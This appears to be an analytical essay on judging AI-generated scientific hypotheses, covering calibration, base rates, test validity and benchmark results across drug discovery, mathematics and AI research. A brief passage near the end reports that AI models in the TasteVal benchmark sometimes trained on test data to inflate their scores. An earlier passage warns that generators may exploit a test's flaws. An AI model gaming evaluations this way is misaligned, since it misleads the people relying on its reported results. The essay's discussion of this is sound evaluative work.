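Insilico reached a drug candidate about 18 months after discovering the target, but it will not have a Phase 3 result until about 2029. A company that waits for such results will learn almost nothing about the AI system it currently uses to propose targets. It can learn much sooner from questions it settles every few months, such as whether disabling the target changes patients' cells as predicted.

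The generator has to give a probability for each answer before the experiment. After enough experiments, the company groups the predictions by probability and checks how often each group came true. This is a test of calibration. The numbers here are invented:

| Generator's probability | Predictions | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| 30% | 60 | 8 | 13% |
| 60% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
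| 80% | 20 | 6 | 30% |

This generator is badly overconfident. Its average Brier score is 0.18, worse than the 0.12 it would get by always predicting the overall rate of 14%. But its ranking is still informative, since the predictions it gave high probabilities came true about four times as often as those it gave low ones. The company can keep the ranking and correct the probabilities by reading "80%" as roughly 30%. That correction will need updating, because it rests on only 20 predictions and the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

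Good calibration isn't enough, because a generator that assigned 14% to every target would be perfectly calibrated here but useless for choosing between them.

### Comparing the generator with people and chance

A 30% pass rate is evidence that the generator picks good targets only if random genes pass less often. The company should therefore test the generator's targets, its own scientists' targets and random genes in the same blinded experiment. The random genes should come from the same pool the generator searched. PandaOmics searched only kinases that looked novel and easy to drug, so a fair test would compare TNIK with random kinases that meet those conditions.

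Suppose each set has 40 targets, and 12 of the generator's pass, compared with 10 of the scientists' and four of the random ones. The generator is probably better than chance. Its pass rate is five percentage points higher than the scientists', but the uncertainty ranges from about 15 points lower to 25 points higher, so the company can't yet tell which is better.

The random genes also make it possible to estimate the generator's base rate, *b*. Let *q* be the share of its hypotheses that pass, *f* the share of false hypotheses that pass and *s* the sensitivity. Every pass comes from either a true or a false hypothesis, so *q* = *sb* + *f*(1 − *b*), which rearranges to

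*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Nearly all random genes are false targets, so their 10% pass rate is a good estimate of *f*. If known successes pass 80% of the time, the generator's base rate is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 29%. The scientists' base rate is about 21%. With only 40 targets, the generator's base rate could be anywhere from 9% to 49%, but even 9% is much better than guessing. These rates are the share of targets that are true in the laboratory system, and the share that would help patients will be lower.

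A company can also check its generator's rankings against other companies' trials. The generator may rank hundreds of targets that the company never pursues, and each year other companies finish trials on some of them. If the company saved the whole list with its date, it can use those results to see whether targets near the top succeed more often than targets near the bottom. The saved list also prevents the company from remembering only the successes it predicted.

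Tests of target prediction should use an outcome that reflects biology. Ren and colleagues describe a time-split "time machine" test of whether their models could predict which targets drug companies later took up. PandaOmics also uses text data to follow and project research trends. A system that is good at forecasting companies' interests could do very well on such a test even if it could not identify which targets work. A stricter version would include only targets that entered Phase 2 and test whether the system could predict which of them helped patients.

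Early laboratory outcomes can mislead in a similar way. A generator that learns to choose targets that change cells in a dish may improve at that without getting better at finding targets that help patients. The company should periodically check whether targets that passed its early tests have done better in later ones, and use a different test if they haven't.

### Returning failures to the model

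Verge's chief executive, Alice Zhang, told BioPharma Dive that lessons from setbacks can improve the platform. This is reasonable, but the benefit depends on what the company records. If it records only that PIKfyve failed as a target in ALS, the model may learn to reject a good target that was tested at the wrong dose.

A failed trial is much stronger evidence against a target if tests confirm that the drug blocked the target in the right tissue. Suppose a target has a 25% chance of being right. If it is wrong, the trial will fail 95% of the time. If it is right, the trial may still fail 40% of the time because of the dose, the drug or the choice of patients. After a failure, the chance that the target is right falls to about 12%. If tests confirm that the drug blocked the target, so that a trial of a right target would have failed only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 3%. These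 tests have to be done during the trial.

A failure should also lower the model's confidence in related proposals. If Verge's generator had suggested other targets because of the same lysosome problem in ALS, those should be re-examined, while its proposals for unrelated diseases should hardly change. Graph models don't make such distinctions automatically. One failed trial among millions of links can also have little effect on a model, and fitting the model too closely to a handful of failures could stop it from proposing whole families of good targets.

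Until there are many failures, it is safer to use them to correct the generator's probabilities, as in the calibration table, than to retrain the model on them. The company should also hold back some failures and some successes from every round of training. Otherwise it can't tell whether the retrained model has improved or has only memorised the results.

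## Lessons for automated science outside drug discovery

Drug companies need elaborate vetting because testing a target is slow and expensive, and success in cells or mice is weak evidence of success in patients. Scientists in other fields use the same kinds of AI system, but some can check an idea in seconds. Which lessons carry over depends largely on how good a field's tests are.

### Why a better test can beat more candidates

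Drug research became much faster long before language models. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that new methods let a chemist make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year, and that automated screening cut the cost of testing compounds against proteins tenfold. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

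Their explanation uses a simple model in which every candidate has two scores. *Y* is its result in a test, such as a mouse experiment, and *R* is how well it would do in patients. Both scores follow bell curves, and the correlation between them, ρ, is the test's predictive validity. If ρ is 1, the test ranks candidates exactly as patients' results would, and if ρ is 0, the ranking is worthless. The company advances candidates that score at least *y*ₜ on the test, and a candidate is truly good if *R* is at least *r*ₜ. The PPV, here the share of advanced candidates that are good, is then

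PPV = P(*Y* ≥ *y*ₜ and *R* ≥ *r*ₜ) / P(*Y* ≥ *y*ₜ)

A company that screens more candidates can afford a higher threshold, because it will still have something to advance. Suppose 1% of candidates are good, and the company advances either the best one in 1,000 or the best one in 10,000. The formula gives these approximate PPVs:

| Correlation between test and patients | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 |
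|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

With a correlation of 0.4, screening ten times as many candidates raises the PPV from 14% to 21%. Improving the correlation to 0.5 raises the PPV to 23% with no extra candidates. When the test is very poor, extra candidates hardly help. Scannell and Bosley found that a 0.1 improvement in correlation beat a tenfold increase in throughput over much of the range they examined. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss the improvement in correlation as experimental noise and regard the increase in throughput as a big advance.

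Several weaker tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In one example, each test passes the top tenth of candidates. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 need 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 need 70. Both combinations still have a lower positive predictive value (PPV) than the single test. Adding a second test can reduce the PPV if it mostly duplicates the first and is only weakly related to patients' results.

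The model assumes that good candidates are rare and that the company advances only a few. Scannell and Bosley also tried distributions other than the bell curve, and the results were often similar but sometimes different. The model also assumes that the correlation is as strong among the top scorers as among the rest, which is more worrying for AI. If a generator learns to score well on a test, its top-scoring proposals may be the ones that exploit the test's flaws. The model also leaves out prices, so a company can't use it to work out whether a 0.1 improvement in correlation would cost less than ten times as many candidates.

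The correlation is also very hard to measure. To estimate a correlation of 0.5 to within 0.1, a company would need about 220 drugs with known results in patients, and few diseases have that many. The drugs would also be a biased sample, since most reached patients only after doing well in earlier tests. Scannell and Bosley recommend giving more weight to experienced scientists' judgement of which tests are valid. This is less reassuring because cancer researchers were bad at predicting the replications of mouse studies.

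Their account of why drug research became less productive is more speculative. They suggest that good laboratory models of a disease lead to good treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases with worse models. The calculation shows that such a decline in the models' validity could cancel out huge gains in speed, but it doesn't establish that this happened.

Generators make it easy to lengthen the list of candidates, but the figures in the table hold only if the share of true hypotheses stays the same. When a laboratory uses a test with a correlation of 0.5 and advances only the best-scoring hypothesis, lengthening the list from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the PPV from 23% to 35% if 1% of the hypotheses are still true. The gain disappears if that share falls to a little over 0.4%, and the PPV drops to about 10% if it falls to 0.1%. A generator whose hypotheses are better than the existing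 ones would both lengthen the list and raise the share that are true. Otherwise, a laboratory with money for either more hypotheses or a better test should usually start with the test.

### Evidence that testing is becoming the bottleneck

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

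Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years. Of those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

The scientists joined through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The survey recorded what scientists believe about their backlogs and had no comparison group of similar scientists who don't use AI. A backlog can grow because of tighter laboratory budgets as well as more ideas. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the study didn't examine the quality of the waiting hypotheses. This omission matters because a long queue can be useful or a burden, depending on whether scientists can pick out the best ideas.

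*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) used OpenAI's data on its own users to analyse more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Faster reading and writing may do little for discovery if experiments take as long as before.

Evidence on discovery itself is scarce, and some of it has been discredited. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) carries an editor's note about a 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on AI in research. After an internal review, MIT said it had no confidence in the study's data or conclusions.

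### Missing null results and shared errors

If AI changes what scientists publish, it also changes the evidence available to later generators. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao and colleagues analysed 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They used software to search every sentence of each abstract for null claims, which are statements that something had no effect, no relationship or no difference. On average, 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science had none.

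The share without null claims had been falling, perhaps because of efforts to make science more open and reliable. It rose sharply in both fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with a larger rise in medicine, where researchers use AI more. Bao and colleagues attribute the rise to language models.

The timing and the larger change in medicine are consistent with that explanation, but comparing two fields before and after one date can't establish it. Many papers published in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT existed, so an immediate jump would point to some other cause. The mix of papers may also have changed. Reviews and case reports may contain no null claim because they test nothing, so more of them would raise the share.

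Language models could also have changed the abstracts without changing the research. The classifier relies on phrases such as "no effect", so it may miss a null result if a scientist asks ChatGPT to polish an abstract and it replaces "no difference" with "comparable". Checking the full text of a sample of papers would help to separate these explanations, as would comparing authors who adopted AI with similar authors who didn't. But for a generator that reads mainly abstracts, a null result that appears only in the full text is almost as hard to find as an unpublished one.

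Bao and colleagues also built a simulation in which many studies estimate the same effects. Each estimate is the sum of the true effect, a bias that all the studies share, and an error specific to that study. Greater use of AI produces more studies, but it also increases the shared bias, makes the studies' errors more alike, and removes more of the null results.

A standard formula shows why similar errors do so much damage. If each study's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of *k*, the average of *n* studies has an error variance of

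*k* + (1 − *k*) / *n*

If each study has an error variance of 1, the average of ten independent studies has an error variance of 0.1. The average of a hundred studies whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2 has an error variance of 0.208, so it is less accurate despite including ten times as many studies. Adding more studies with the same correlation cannot bring the variance below 0.2.

In the simulation, a mixture of AI and human work was better than either no AI or full automation. The best level of AI use was lower in mature fields, which already have many studies. Removing null results raised the published averages, especially for small effects, and reduced the field's overall knowledge score from 0.76 to 0.47.

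The simulation's results follow from the assumption that AI increases shared errors and suppresses null results, so they aren't evidence that it does. It is unclear how strong the shared errors are in practice. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, found that 12 leading models from four providers tended to propose similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. But Bao and colleagues found that models that reason before answering proposed more varied ideas than models that don't. Similar hypotheses also need not lead to similar errors if laboratories test them in different ways.

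### Mathematics and AI research

Mathematics is the clearest exception to the bottleneck. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Bisht and colleagues note that such software either accepts the proof or returns a detailed list of errors within seconds. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, the test has a correlation of almost 1. A generator that is wrong 9,999 times in 10,000 could therefore be extremely valuable in mathematics, though it would be useless for choosing drug targets.

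Progress has been correspondingly fast. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes AI as rapidly solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics. People still have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes that statement. They also want to understand the result. *Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026) quotes DeepMind researcher Thang Luong, who expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

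Research on AI itself is harder to check than a proof, but much easier to check than a drug target. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each participant proposed experiments, had the same coding agent run them, and interpreted the results, using up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

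The main measure was how much computing a participant needed to reach a given score, so a model that needed half as much as the expert was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though their final scores have improved more slowly.

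This is strong evidence that AI can choose good experiments when it gets quick and accurate feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with such feedback, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. When they withheld the scoring method from the models in four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's efficiency fell by a similar proportion. The experts in this comparison had been able to see their scores. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, but the result suggests that good feedback accounts for much of the models' success.

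Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than noise. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. Replication is therefore still a weakness for models, even when it takes hours instead of months.

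One variant of Opus 5.0, which had to keep thinking between experiments, often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the 95% range runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so it may not have been more efficient at all. Any gain may also have come from other effects of the extra thinking, so this is only weak evidence that stopping rules help machines too.

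None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the tasks may have rewarded skilful combinations of existing methods.

Models do less well at choosing which questions to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, while other researchers did so an estimated 77% of the time. Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

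*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' proposals with the papers that research communities later published. The models matched the communities' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This kind of comparison gives a low score to a brilliant idea that nobody else had.

### Comparing fields by how well they can check results

The table compares typical checks in four fields. The times are rough, and they vary a great deal within each field.

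| Field | Check | Typical time | What a successful result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof-checking software | Seconds | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| AI research | Score on data kept out of training | Minutes, after hours of training | Whether the gain is luck, and whether it holds in larger models |
| Materials science | Computer simulation | Hours | Whether anyone can make the material |
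| Materials science | Making and measuring the material | Up to months | Whether the measurement reflects the material or a flaw in the sample |
| Drug discovery | Experiments in cells or animals | Months | Whether the effect carries over to patients |
| Drug discovery | Trials in patients | Years | Whether the drug worked through the proposed target |

The more a test costs, the more vetting should come before it. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 ideas, of which ten are true. If a reliable check costs $1, a scientist can check them all for $10,000 and doesn't need a ranking or an expert panel. If each check costs $50,000, checking them all would cost $500 million, so the scientist has to choose carefully which ones to test. Base rates, shortlists and genetic evidence are most useful where tests are expensive.

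People and machines learn from their mistakes sooner when they get results faster. TasteVal's participants could correct a bad idea the same day, while Insilico Medicine will wait until about 2029 to learn whether a large trial supports its AI-proposed lung target.

The reliability of a check matters most, because when ideas are easy to generate, a quick but faulty check can let through many false findings. Even in AI research, a model can get a high score by training on the data meant for testing it. This was the most common rule violation in TasteVal submissions, though Jaffe and Sherburn found no rule-breaking in the final submissions of the current leading models. Controls, random comparisons and data that the system hasn't seen are therefore necessary in any field where a false claim can pass the test.

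A claim can be hard to check even when all the research is done on a computer. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can complete the whole research cycle digitally. But in the audit of Kosmos, experts confirmed most of its statements about data and little more than half of its interpretations. Rerunning an analysis can take only minutes, but it can still fail to show whether the correlation has the proposed cause.

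Keeping a record of failures also helps outside biology. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 chemistry experiment in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on previously unpublished failed reactions. The model predicted the conditions for making a group of new compounds better than experienced chemists did.

Bisht and colleagues also propose a central registry for all AI-generated hypotheses. If scientists registered each hypothesis before testing it, others could see how many failed for each one that succeeded. But an agent can produce thousands of hypotheses in a day, so the registry would be much more useful if it also recorded which ones somebody chose to test and the results.

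### Whether automated laboratories could replicate findings at scale

Robots could, in principle, make checking cheaper in the fields that need it most. The robot Eve has already tested 74 published statements about breast cancer cells. A larger network of robots could test thousands, following the same written procedure every time and publishing every failure.

For now, this would work only for some kinds of experiment. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford, told Hall that robots are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Google DeepMind adds that cells need time to grow, however fast the robot is. It recommends public investment and cites a $100 million American programme for a national network of facilities. The company has a commercial interest,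 since it makes agents whose ideas need testing and is investing in automated laboratories, but the argument for shared facilities doesn't depend on that interest.

Replication on this scale would catch lucky results and badly described methods, but it would be much less effective at catching experiments that are repeatable but misleading. Scannell and Bosley simulated many laboratory tests and found that those with higher predictive validity also tended to give more consistent results, so poor repeatability is at least a warning sign of low validity.

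The formula for shared errors also applies to a network of a hundred robots that use the same materials. After a few successful repeats, the network should therefore switch to conceptual replications, which test the same hypothesis by other methods.

Automated laboratories might be most useful for testing how well laboratory models of disease predict drugs' effects in patients. Scannell and Bosley suggest assembling standard collections of drugs and running them through different models of a disease. Robots could do much of this repetitive work, and researchers could then see which models best separate the drugs that helped patients from those that didn't. The number of drugs with known results in patients would still limit how precisely anyone could compare the models, and more robots can't increase that number.
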